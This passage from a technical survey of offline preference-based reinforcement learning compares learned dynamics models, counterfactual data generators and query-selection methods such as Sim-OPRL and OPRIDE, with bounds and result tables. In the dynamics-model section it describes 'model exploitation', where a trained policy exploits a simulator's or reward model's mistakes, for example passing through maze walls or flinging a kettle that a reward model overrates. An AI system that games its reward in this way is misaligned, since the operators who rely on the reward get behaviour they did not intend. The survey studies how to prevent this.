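1. Train several networks on the log, each from different random starting weights.
2. Take a recorded state as the starting point.
3. Choose an action with the learned policy and draw the next state from one network's prediction.
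4. Compare the networks' predictions, and flag the step if they disagree widely.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the segment is long enough or a flag ends it.

In Sim-OPRL, a method for choosing queries, people compare rollouts of this sort. Lu and colleagues stress that ordinary simulation cannot answer strict counterfactual questions because it draws random samples for the whole population and does not use the noise from a particular recorded run.

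Small errors add up over a rollout, so a model that is 99% right at each step may be wrong about a large share of whole segments. The error is often measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the predicted and the true next state is at most 0.01 for every state and action, then a simulated step can match a real step at least 99% of the time. Over 50 steps, the chance that the two runs differ at some point is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Multiplying the chances of a match at each step gives a tighter bound of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.39.

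The error in expected return grows even faster with length. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, then by the same argument the error is at most about 12 out of a possible 50 over 50 steps, and at most 3 over 25 steps. Halving the length cuts the bound to a quarter because a run that diverges from reality early stays wrong for more steps.

Even this is too optimistic offline, because it assumes an error of 0.01 in the states that the new policy visits, while a test on held-out recordings measures the error in the states that the behaviour policy visited. Training widens the gap between these two errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes how a policy trained inside a learned model may exploit the model's mistakes, for example by passing through the walls of a simulated maze, and calls this model exploitation. The same thing happens with a reward model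 when a policy flings the kettle because the reward model overrates flinging it.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. A five-step rollout from a recorded state has a bound of 0.05. Short rollouts also suit preference queries, which often use short segments. But they stay close to the logged data, so they can't be used to see where a new policy ends up.

Another remedy is to use the flags in the algorithm to check whether the log supports each step. Disagreement between networks is a useful warning, but agreement guarantees little because networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake. In policy training, the usual remedy is pessimism about uncertain steps, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this limits exploration and generalisation.

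When choosing queries, a strict support check may also discard the rollouts that matter most to the policy error. If no recorded run contains a flung kettle, the networks will probably disagree about where the kettle lands. Discarding the rollout keeps a physically doubtful trajectory away from the labeller, but it also prevents the label that would have corrected the reward. It may be better to keep the first part of the rollout, in which the arm swings and lets go, because a person can dislike the throw without knowing where the kettle lands.

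### Using preferences to repair the dynamics model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest correcting the dynamics model with human comparisons. A labeller sees two simulated segments and says which is more physically realistic. Even people who could not demonstrate a task well can tell at once that a cup has passed through a table.

The wording of the question can change which rollout a person chooses. In one of the paper's examples, two rollouts lead from the same start to the same goal in a maze. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three by cutting through a wall. If people are asked which is better at the task, they may choose the shorter one, and a reward model fitted to that label would encourage the policy to exploit the error. They will choose the longer one if asked which is more realistic.

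The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one substitution. The return of a segment gives way to its log-likelihood under the dynamics model $\hat T$,

$$\ell(A) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Lowering the loss makes the transitions of the chosen segment more likely and those of the other segment less likely.

Used on its own, this requires a very large number of labels. In small grid puzzles, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million to reach errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW, their version that needs fewer labels, starts from a model already trained on a log. It picks starting states in proportion to an ensemble's disagreement, rolls the model out with random actions, collects labels, updates the model and repeats. The table shows the share of maze transitions the model predicted correctly after 1,600 labels, with 95%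 confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | Random starting states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 ± 3.6 | 89.7 ± 3.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 ± 2.1 | 93.2 ± 2.4 | 97.2 ± 1.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 94.4 ± 1.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 ± 2.0 | 93.2 ± 2.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |

Most of the gain in the two larger mazes comes from the labels themselves, and the intervals of the two repair methods overlap there. Choosing the starting states also helped on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Adding 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, whereas RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that random selection overwrites correct predictions with updates from inaccurate rollouts.

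The evidence falls well short of establishing a working method for offline preference learning. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the tests do not measure how well people would do. The main experiments measure the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not the return of a policy trained in it. The number of labels is also large compared with the 60 that Zhou and Biyik used to fit useful reward models. When one person supplies both realism and preference labels, each realism comparison replaces a preference comparison that could have improved the reward.

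### Reusing the recorded chance events

A generator can also keep the noise of the recorded run, as the strict procedure requires. Lu and colleagues train a generator, which maps a state, an action and a noise value to the next state, together with an encoder, which estimates all three from the next state. A third network tries to tell the joint outputs of the two apart, and training continues until it cannot. For each recorded transition, the method then draws other actions at random from the permitted range, feeds them to the generator with the inferred noise, and adds the predicted next states to the training data. Each new transition starts from a recorded state and lasts one step, so errors do not compound within the generated data.

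Lu and colleagues designed their method with healthcare in mind, where each patient has few records and patients respond differently to the same treatment. A second version of the method therefore infers a hidden factor for each patient from the recent history and groups similar patients. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, converges to the optimal values on the enlarged data. The proof takes the transition dynamics as given and requires finitely many states and actions.

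*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharing chance events between the recorded and counterfactual trajectories can help. Its counterfactual world model takes the recorded transition as an extra input and predicts how that transition would differ under another action. The paper compares an ordinary world model to a program that generates pictures, and its own model to one that edits them. If traffic on a road is hard to predict but the effect of one's own steering is simple, editing the recorded traffic is easier than generating it from scratch.

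When a simulator can replay the same noise with different actions, the model can learn from the resulting pairs. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues start with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction in many small steps. They run a deterministic version of these steps backwards from the recorded next state to recover the noise that would have produced it, then run the steps forwards from that noise with another action to get the counterfactual. The result can be exact even when the original model is wrong about how often each kind of noise occurs, because the replay never draws new noise.

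Sharing chance events between two runs can reduce the variance of an action's estimated effect, because luck common to both runs cancels when one return is subtracted from the other. Whether it does depends on the causal model, as the kettle grasps show. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the slow grasp's score minus the quick one's averages zero under all three accounts. The variance of that difference is 0 if a wet handle makes both grasps fail, 0.5 if the grasps slip independently, and 1 if each succeeds only when the other fails. Compared with independent runs, sharing chance events therefore makes the estimate less noisy in the first case and noisier in the last.

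Kim and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ measure how much chance changes the return whatever the agent does, and let $\sigma_{\text{inter}}$ measure how much chance changes the effect of the actions. Their estimator compares a recorded run with $m-1$ counterfactual branches, and it has a lower variance than the same estimator with independent branches whenever

$$\sigma_{\text{luck}} \ge \big(1+\sqrt{m+4}\big)\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}.$$

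With $m = 4$, luck must be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. They also prove that the estimator is unbiased for any causal model that matches the true transition probabilities, if the counterfactuals are exact for that model. A wrong account of how chance links the grasps therefore increases the estimator's variance but does not bias it.

The most realistic test is Chrome's dinosaur game, in which an agent jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. The table gives the average percentage of obstacles that the trained agent hit across 15 training runs, along with the spread.

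| Source of the branches | Independent chance events | Shared chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Real game | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 3.29 ± 0.36 |
| Learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 3.77 ± 1.15 |

A percentage cannot fall below zero, so a spread of 14 around an average of 8 means that a few runs with independent branches failed badly while most did much better than average. Sharing chance events seems to have helped mainly by preventing these failures. The gap is about the same in both rows, so a learned model's poorer predictions cannot be the main cause.

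Kim and colleagues trained their agents online with known rewards, and nobody has shown the same gain with preference labels. The gain would plausibly carry over to estimates of the difference in fitted return between two policies, which use the same subtraction. Showing the labeller two segments with the same conditions might also help. If the labeller prefers a slow grasp on a dry handle to a quick grasp on a wet one, the label may depend more on the handle than on the grasp. When the handle is wet in both segments, they differ only in what the arm did and in its consequences.

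### Recombining recorded parts

Some generators do not predict dynamics. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) builds new transitions from parts of recorded ones. Its method, CoDA, works because most objects do not affect each other most of the time. For example, two billiard balls can collide, but they move independently while they are on opposite sides of the table.

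CoDA takes two recorded transitions and determines which parts of the state influence which others in each. It looks for a part that is independent of the rest in both transitions, and swaps that part between them, along with its actions and its next state. Then it checks that the parts are still independent in the new combination, and rejects the result if they aren't, for example because the swap has put two balls in the same place.

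Suppose a second arm stirs a pot at the far end of the kitchen. From 1,000 recorded transitions in which the arms are out of each other's reach, CoDA can pair any movement of one arm with any movement of the other, producing up to $1{,}000^2$ (one million) transitions. With $m$ independent parts and $n$ transitions, the maximum is $n^m$. Each part keeps the chance events from its own recording, so CoDA does not need to infer or simulate anything.

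Pitis and colleagues report that the extra data made learning significantly more efficient, including on fixed logs. But the method requires a state divided into objects, and in general it must learn from data which objects interact. If it misses an interaction, it will produce impossible transitions. It also cannot generate a movement that no part makes in the log, so it would generate flung kettles only from a log that already contains some. Pitis and colleagues warn that prioritizing some of the generated data may introduce a selection bias that makes previously independent parts dependent on each other. This warning applies to any weighting scheme.

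### Retrieving and moving towards better neighbours

A recorded run that started similarly and went better must be physically possible, because it happened. *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement* (Krieger, Zhao et al., 2026) uses such runs to learn how to revise a poor one. A network compresses each trajectory into a short list of numbers. For each poor run, the method searches the nearest neighbours in this compressed space for one whose return is higher by a set margin. A second network then learns the direction from the poor run to the better one. To revise a new run, the method moves its compressed form in the learned direction and decodes the result into a trajectory. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how far it moves.

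On logs of a simulated ant in a maze, revising a trajectory raised its predicted return by 69 on average. Substituting the nearest better neighbour raised it by 63, and substituting a random better run raised it by 118. Revision changed the actions least, by an average of 1.41, compared with 1.83 for the nearest better neighbour and 2.18 for a random better run. Learning from better runs that were not neighbours lowered the predicted return by 11.

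Krieger and colleagues estimated the gains with a network that predicts returns. They never ran the revised trajectories, and they leave open whether the decoded trajectories are feasible. They state that they use "counterfactual" in a looser sense than causal inference does. The method assumes that neighbours differ in return because of their decisions and not because of unobserved differences, so if a run succeeded because the handle was dry, the method could wrongly attribute that success to the grasp. It also needs a return for every run. In offline preference learning, the returns would have to come from the reward model, and if that model scores flinging too highly, the "better" neighbours will be the runs closest to a fling.

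### Editing runs with a language model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, have a language model write the alternatives. PRIMT is an online method that replaces the human labeller with language models and models that interpret images. Before training, a language model writes programs that attempt the task, and running these under varied conditions gives 200 starting trajectories. During training, whenever one trajectory clearly wins a comparison, a language model makes slightly worse copies of the winner:

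1. It identifies the steps that explain the preference.
2. It changes one of them a little, for example by delaying the gripper, and smooths two or three steps on either side.
3. It compares the copy with the original, and PRIMT keeps the copy only if the original wins.

Wang and colleagues name these steps abduction, action and prediction after the causal procedure, but they use the terms differently. Their abduction step infers the reason behind a preference, whereas the strict version infers chance events. Their prediction step predicts which trajectory is preferred, without calculating what the environment would have done next. The two filters limit the size of the edit and check its effect on the preference, but they don't check whether the edited trajectory is physically possible. If the edit briefly opens the gripper during the lift, a real kettle would fall, but the kettle in the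 copy keeps rising because the later steps come from the original trajectory.

The copies are meant to show the reward model which moment decided the comparison. For this, PRIMT adds a loss for each pair of an original with states $s_t$ and a copy with states $s'_t$:

$$\sum_{t\ \text{edited}} \log\!\big(1+e^{\hat r(s'_t)-\hat r(s_t)}\big) + \sum_{t\ \text{unedited}} \big(\hat r(s_t)-\hat r(s'_t)\big)^2.$$

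The first sum pushes the reward of the original above that of the copy at the edited steps, and the second keeps their rewards equal elsewhere. The second sum is zero for any reward model where the two trajectories are identical, so it can affect the rewards only at steps that the smoothing has changed. If exactly one step differs, the first sum equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, since the rewards of all other steps cancel. Adding the extra loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, then raises the pair's query weight from 1 to $1+\lambda$. Wang and colleagues do not describe it this way, but their ablation therefore comes close to testing the effect of giving generated pairs more weight.

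The ablation used the coefficient $R^2$ to measure how well the learned reward followed the true reward over time. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a value below 0 is worse than predicting a constant.

| Task | PRIMT | Copies without the extra loss | No copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stacking a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
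| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The full method did best on all five tasks. On two of them, picking up an object and opening a door, adding the copies without the extra loss made the match worse than using no copies. Generated comparisons can therefore do harm, and how the loss treats them can matter more than whether they are included.

Across eight simulated tasks with five training runs each, PRIMT outperformed the other methods that take their labels from such models, and it came close to preference learning with labels from the true reward. On a real robot arm, it lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10, compared with 4 and 2 for an earlier method. These scores reflect the whole system, including the starting trajectories and the procedure for combining labels. Separate tests on opening a door and picking up an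 object are better evidence for the copies. In those tests, performance fell markedly when Wang and colleagues removed either the copies or the extra loss.

Wang and colleagues put PRIMT's average model fees at about 80 to 124 dollars, depending on the group of tasks, and estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost 1,000 to 2,000 dollars. Using a smaller language model reduced the fees by 94% but lowered performance by 16 to 26%.

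Unphysical copies could do more damage offline, where no new behaviour is collected to correct errors in the reward model. One could at least run each copy through a learned dynamics model and discard those with very improbable transitions, such as the kettle rising without a gripper.

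## Choosing which trajectory pairs to have labelled

A log of 1,000 trajectories contains 499,500 pairs, and a person may have time to compare a few dozen. Choosing which ones to compare amounts to giving those pairs a query weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The learner must set a pair's weight before the pair is labelled, so the weight can depend on the two trajectories and on earlier labels, but not on the pair's own label. Any selection rule therefore needs a prediction of how much a label would help.

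Some published rules for choosing pairs are designed to estimate the reward accurately everywhere, while others are designed only to identify the best policy, which can take far fewer labels.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, takes its pairs from the log. It starts with labels on a few random pairs, such as five for a small maze and 50 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It fits several reward models to these labels, each from different random starting weights. It then scores randomly drawn pairs of recorded segments, has a person label the highest-scoring pairs, refits the models and repeats.

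One possible score is the models' disagreement about the winner, $p(1-p)$. Another is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward model once the person has answered. If $M$ reward models give $A$ the winning probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_M$, the gain is

$$I = h\Big(\frac1M\sum_m P_m\Big) - \frac1M\sum_m h(P_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $h$ is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is overall. The second term removes the part that comes from human inconsistency, which would remain even if we knew the right reward model.

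The two scores can rank pairs quite differently, because disagreement counts votes and ignores how confident each model is. With two reward models:

| Predicted chance that $A$ wins | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 bits |

Information gain did not clearly perform better in practice, although it seems the better score in theory. Shin and colleagues compared the scores on five tasks they picked because the reward makes a difference there, with labels computed from the true reward. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

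| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random log | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but in their table random choice scored higher on merging traffic. The leads on the other tasks are also uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. When they recompute the averages with less weight on the best and worst runs, disagreement's lead on the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than one. The kitchen percentages vary widely because even with the true reward, the raw score there was only 0.3.

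Selecting pairs by disagreement also requires decent initial reward models. On HalfCheetah, its advantage over random selection was largest with 50 initial labels and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few to make the disagreement meaningful, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without any selection.

### Uncertainty that does not affect the policy

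Both scores share a weakness, which a small invented example makes visible. Suppose that four reward models fit the kitchen robot's labels equally well and give these returns:

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle on the stove | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Kettle on the tray | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Hovering | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tapping the counter | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

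The models split evenly on stove against tray and on hovering against tapping, so disagreement is 0.25 for both pairs. Information gain is higher for hovering against tapping, at 0.87 bits compared with 0.47, because the returns of that pair differ by 4 instead of 2. But no model ranks hovering or tapping first, and knowing their order doesn't help determine whether the kettle belongs on the stove or the tray.

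If the four models are equally likely, a learner that guesses between stove and tray has an expected policy error of 1. One label comparing stove with tray reduces this to 0.24, because the person picks the better place 88% of the time and the wrong choice has a policy error of 2. A label comparing hovering with tapping leaves it at 1. The policy-error identity also supports labelling stove against tray, since it includes only behaviour that might come from the best policy or the learned policy.

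### Sim-OPRL: comparing policies that could still be best

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into a fully offline algorithm called Sim-OPRL. People compare rollouts from a learned dynamics model instead of recorded segments. The practical version works as follows:

1. Fit five dynamics models to random samples of the log. Their largest disagreement about the next state, multiplied by the largest possible return, gives a penalty $u_T(s,a)$.
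2. Fit five reward models to the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy with the highest return in the learned dynamics after subtracting a multiple of $u_T$ at every step. These policies are the candidates that could still be best.
4. Roll out each candidate ten times in the learned dynamics. Among rollouts of different candidates, pick the pair for which the reward models' predicted winning probabilities lie furthest apart.
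5. Get a label for the pair, and return to step 2 until the labels run out.
6. Train the final policy on the average reward model, minus penalties for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

In the kitchen example, the policies from models 1 and 2 put the kettle on the stove, and those from models 3 and 4 put it on the tray. Hovering and tapping trajectories never become candidates, so the person compares putting the kettle on the stove with putting it on the tray.

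The algorithm is optimistic about reward while it chooses queries. A behaviour can become a candidate if any plausible reward model ranks it first, because a label can easily settle whether that ranking is right. The algorithm is pessimistic about dynamics at this stage because preference labels can't show what an action would lead to. When it learns the final policy, it is pessimistic about both, since there are no more labels to correct a mistake. Pace and colleagues removed these features one at a time in a small test environment, and performance fell each time.

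Like a support check, the dynamics penalty may discard the rollout that would expose an error in the reward. Sim-OPRL reduces the resulting risk by also penalising the final policy for the same uncertainty, so a penalty that keeps flinging out of the queries will probably keep the learned policy from flinging too. This protection would be weaker if another algorithm, with a different form of conservatism, trained the final policy.

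### The guarantee and its assumptions

Pace and colleagues prove a bound for an idealised version that solves every fitting and planning problem exactly. It assumes that the chosen classes contain the true reward, the true dynamics and the best policy, that returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With $N_o$ recorded transitions, $N_p$ labels and runs of $H$ steps, the policy error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

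$$\underbrace{H R_{\max} C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o}\log\frac{H\,\mathcal N_T}{\delta}}}_{\epsilon_T,\ \text{from the dynamics}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p}\log\frac{\mathcal N_R}{\delta}}}_{\text{from the reward}}.$$

Here $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants, and $\mathcal N_T$ and $\mathcal N_R$ measure the sizes of the two model classes. The coverage coefficient $C_T$ compares the dynamics models' errors on the best policy's behaviour with their errors on the log. The factor $\kappa$ is large when some answers are nearly certain, because such answers give little information about how large the difference in return is.

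The bound for OPRL has the same first term. Its second term has an extra factor $\alpha C_R$, where $C_R$ measures how much more uncertain the reward models are about the best policy's trajectories than about recorded pairs. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 when pairs are chosen at random and at most 1 when the most uncertain pairs are chosen. In the worst case, choosing uncertain pairs from the log may therefore be no better than choosing at random. Sim-OPRL avoids $C_R$ because its queries come from candidate policies, but it still depends on the log through $C_T$.

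To bring the policy error below a target $\epsilon$, the theorem requires a number of labels proportional to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon_T$ is the dynamics term. A better log can reduce the number of labels required by lowering this term. If the target is 20 and the dynamics term is 10, lowering the term to 5 cuts the requirement by a factor of 2.25, and raising it to 18 multiplies the requirement by 25.

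The bound is of little use for predicting how many labels are needed in practice. If returns range up to 10, as in the kitchen example, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, and the required number of labels grows with $\kappa^2$.

One step of the proof also seems to need a further assumption. It uses a statistical result that limits each plausible reward model's average error over the labelled pairs, but applies that limit to the largest disagreement between any two plausible models on each pair, averaged over pairs. The second quantity can be much larger. For example, if each of 100 plausible models is wrong about a different one of 100 pairs, every model is wrong only 1% of the time, but at least two models disagree about every pair. The proof for OPRL takes the same step, so the contrast between the two bounds is still a helpful guide, but the exact rates may not hold.

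### How many labels Sim-OPRL saved

The experiments do not depend on the proof. Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100. All the offline methods used the same dynamics models and policy training, so the comparison isolates the choice of queries reasonably well. The table gives averages over six repetitions, with 95% confidence intervals. Its last column shows results for an online method that can run its candidates in the real environment.

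| Environment | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 ± 4 | 30 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 |
| Small grid | 105 ± 11 | 66 ± 7 | 49 ± 7 | 32 ± 4 |
| Four-room maze | 92 ± 7 | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah, random log | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

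In the star environment, the log contains two routes, both of which pass through a state with a negative reward. When a person compares two recorded runs, the penalty for that state largely cancels out of the difference in return, so the labels give little information about it, however many pairs the person compares. A simulated run can avoid the state, and comparing it with a run that passes through the state reveals the penalty directly.

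The sepsis task is a simulation with 1,440 patient states and a log of 10,000 simulated patients. Sim-OPRL needed about 65% fewer labels on this task than choosing uncertain recorded pairs did, and 26% fewer on the grid.

Sim-OPRL compares less favourably when the number of labels is fixed. With 30 labels on the random HalfCheetah log, it scored 49 ± 9 and choosing uncertain recorded pairs scored 47 ± 10, no real difference. On a log that mixed medium and expert behaviour, the scores were 80 ± 6 and 72 ± 6 respectively. To save computation, Pace and colleagues chose each uncertain pair from only 45 candidates, so a wider search of the log might have widened or narrowed the gap.

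Better logs generally reduced the number of labels needed, but a log of perfect behaviour was bad to learn from. In the star environment, every run in such a log followed the same route, so there was nothing to compare and little to learn the dynamics from.

### OPRIDE: looking for policy-relevant pairs in the log

OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, also aims at the best policy but uses only recorded segments, so it needs no dynamics model. It trains several reward models on random samples of the labels and, for each one, a value function with a standard offline algorithm. A value function estimates the future reward from a state if the policy acts well from there on. OPRIDE then picks the two segments, and the two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, that maximise

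$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

This quantity can be rearranged into the difference between two estimates of how much better $\tau_1$ is than $\tau_2$. It has the same form as the error on a pair in the policy-error identity, but with a second estimate in place of the unknown true return.

Using values instead of returns makes the rule favour pairs that matter to the policy. With returns, the expression in the kitchen example would be 8 for hovering against tapping and 4 for stove against tray, so the rule would choose the first pair, which is useless. With values, the expression for that pair is close to zero. After either hovering or tapping, the arm can still put the kettle wherever the reward model gives the highest score, so its value is about the same. Yang and colleagues argue more formally that the best policies' value functions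 often form a much simpler class than reward functions, so fewer queries can determine them.

The pessimism comes later, when OPRIDE trains the final policy. In each training batch, the transitions with the most varied value estimates get the smaller discount factor. Values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well. One such step at 0.7 cuts the weight of all later reward by about 30%, and ten in a row leave less than 3% of it. This is cautious only if rewards are positive, as Yang and colleagues assume, because discounting negative rewards more heavily would make an uncertain future look better.

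The theoretical guarantee covers a different algorithm. It chooses two candidate policies and samples a new trajectory from each, whereas the practical OPRIDE chooses recorded segments. For the idealised version, the policy error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}},$$

with $N$ the size of the log, $K$ the number of labels, $C^\dagger$ a coverage coefficient and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The sizes of the value, policy and return-difference classes enter through the logarithms. The Eluder dimension $d$ is, roughly, the number of comparisons that can each still bring a surprise after the earlier answers. The second term halves when the number of labels quadruples. Nothing in the theorem guarantees that a fixed log contains segments as informative as fresh trajectories from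 the two policies.

The experiments test the practical method with ten labels per task. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 points and OPRL 30.4. IDRL, an earlier method that also selects queries for what they reveal about the best policy, averaged 57.0. On six mazes with a simulated ant, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, OPRL 27.1 and IDRL 52.8. IDRL shares much of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL, which suggests that choosing queries that are informative about the best policy matters more than the particular formula.

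A further test on seven robot-arm tasks used OPRIDE's discount schedule throughout and changed only the choice of queries:

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
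| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks, and its average was slightly lower (56.8 compared with 58.1). OPRIDE averaged 83.5, though nearly two thirds of its gain over random choice came from two tasks, inserting the peg and sweeping.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On a task where the arm pushes an object past a wall, these policies scored 81.9, compared with 102.2 for OPRIDE and 7.4 for OPRL. With so few labels, a poor reward model can evidently be much worse than none, and part of OPRIDE's advantage on such tasks comes from avoiding this. On the plain pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1 with its ten labels, barely more than the 57.5 from zero reward.

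### CRED: planning for possible rewards in a simulator

CRED uses counterfactual trajectories more freely, but it is not an offline method. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) consider a delivery robot that must learn how a user trades off distance, time and terrain. They assume that the return is a weighted sum of known route features, $R(\tau)=w\cdot\Phi(\tau)$, so only the feature weights $w$ are unknown. These weights are separate from query weights.

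The learner keeps a probability distribution over $w$ and updates it after each label. To choose a query, it samples many possible values of $w$, keeps a varied subset, and finds the best route under each. It then computes the information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy of $w$, for every pair of these routes and shows the user the pair with the highest gain. This is the same quantity that Shin and colleagues compute from predicted answers, because the mutual information between the answer and the reward is the same in both directions.

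CRED also changes the environment. A user may accept driving across grass if it saves ten minutes but not if it saves one, and a single map may offer only one of these choices. CRED therefore searches over terrain layouts, or over the lengths and slopes of streets, for the one where the best pair of routes is most informative.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users. It reached the true reward within 15 queries, compared with about 25 for the next best method, which chose among random routes. The table shows how far the resulting policies' returns fell short of the best possible in new environments.

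| Source of the queries | Grid with varied terrain | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Best routes under sampled rewards | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Routes planned for the average reward, in designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Full CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Tung and colleagues found that planning for sampled rewards beat random routes only when combined with environment design. One likely reason is that random routes need not reach the goal, so their features vary more. This matters for offline use because planning for rival rewards could work in a learned dynamics model, but redesigning the environment mostly could not. If the model is fitted to data from one kitchen, that data doesn't show what happens in another.

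*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to a tabletop handover task and adds a user study, in which participants preferred CRED and reported a lower mental workload than with other methods. CRED can also use a trajectory optimiser instead of training a separate policy for every sampled reward, which the earlier version described as its main computational burden.

Information gain about the reward suits CRED's aim better than Sim-OPRL's. A preference label that doesn't change a robot's decisions in one environment may still change them in another, which matters if the robot will work in many environments but not if it will only do one task in one kitchen.

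### What the methods need, and what people can judge

| Method | What people compare | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | Recorded segments | Several reward models |
| OPRIDE | Recorded segments | A value function for each reward model |
| Sim-OPRL | Rollouts of a learned dynamics model | Accurate dynamics, and a policy for each reward model |
| CRED | Planned trajectories | A simulator that can be changed, and known reward features |

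Recorded segments have the advantage of being real, and a person can watch them as video if the log includes it. In a pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people labelled such segments. On the medium maze, the policy learned with disagreement scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 obtained with the true reward, and every participant taught the robot to circle an open maze. The pilot shows that people can give usable answers, but the selection saved them no work, because each person labelled 100 random pairs before the algorithm selected from them.

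Sim-OPRL's labels came from the true reward function, which can score any sequence of states and actions, even an absurd one. But a person shown a rollout in which the kettle sinks into the counter might mark it down for the glitch, overlook the glitch, or judge what they think the robot was trying to do. A learned dynamics model also often predicts numbers such as joint angles, which someone must turn into pictures before a layperson can judge them.

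A label on a rollout with physical errors can still carry information about the reward of the states and actions shown, as long as the person judges only what the rollout shows. The error is a problem when it changes the person's answer, as with the maze shortcut through a wall. Small errors that compound over many steps may be worse than obvious ones, because the person has no reason to doubt an impossible run that looks smooth. In the sepsis example, a clinician would probably reject a blood pressure of zero in a walking patient but might accept a recovery that is slightly too fast.

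Pace and colleagues see an advantage in having experts label synthetic patients, because hospitals restrict access to real records. Whether that works depends on how clinicians judge synthetic patients, which the simulation did not test. A useful trial would show the same experts recorded and simulated pairs with known differences in return and measure how often they choose the better trajectory in each group. If accuracy drops sharply on simulated pairs, compensating for the extra mistakes could use up the labels that Sim-OPRL saves.

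## Weighting labelled queries when the reward is fitted

After people have labelled the queries, weights can still make the reward model fit best on the pairs that matter to the current policy. This helps mainly when the model could not have fitted all the pairs without weights.

### The importance-weighted loss

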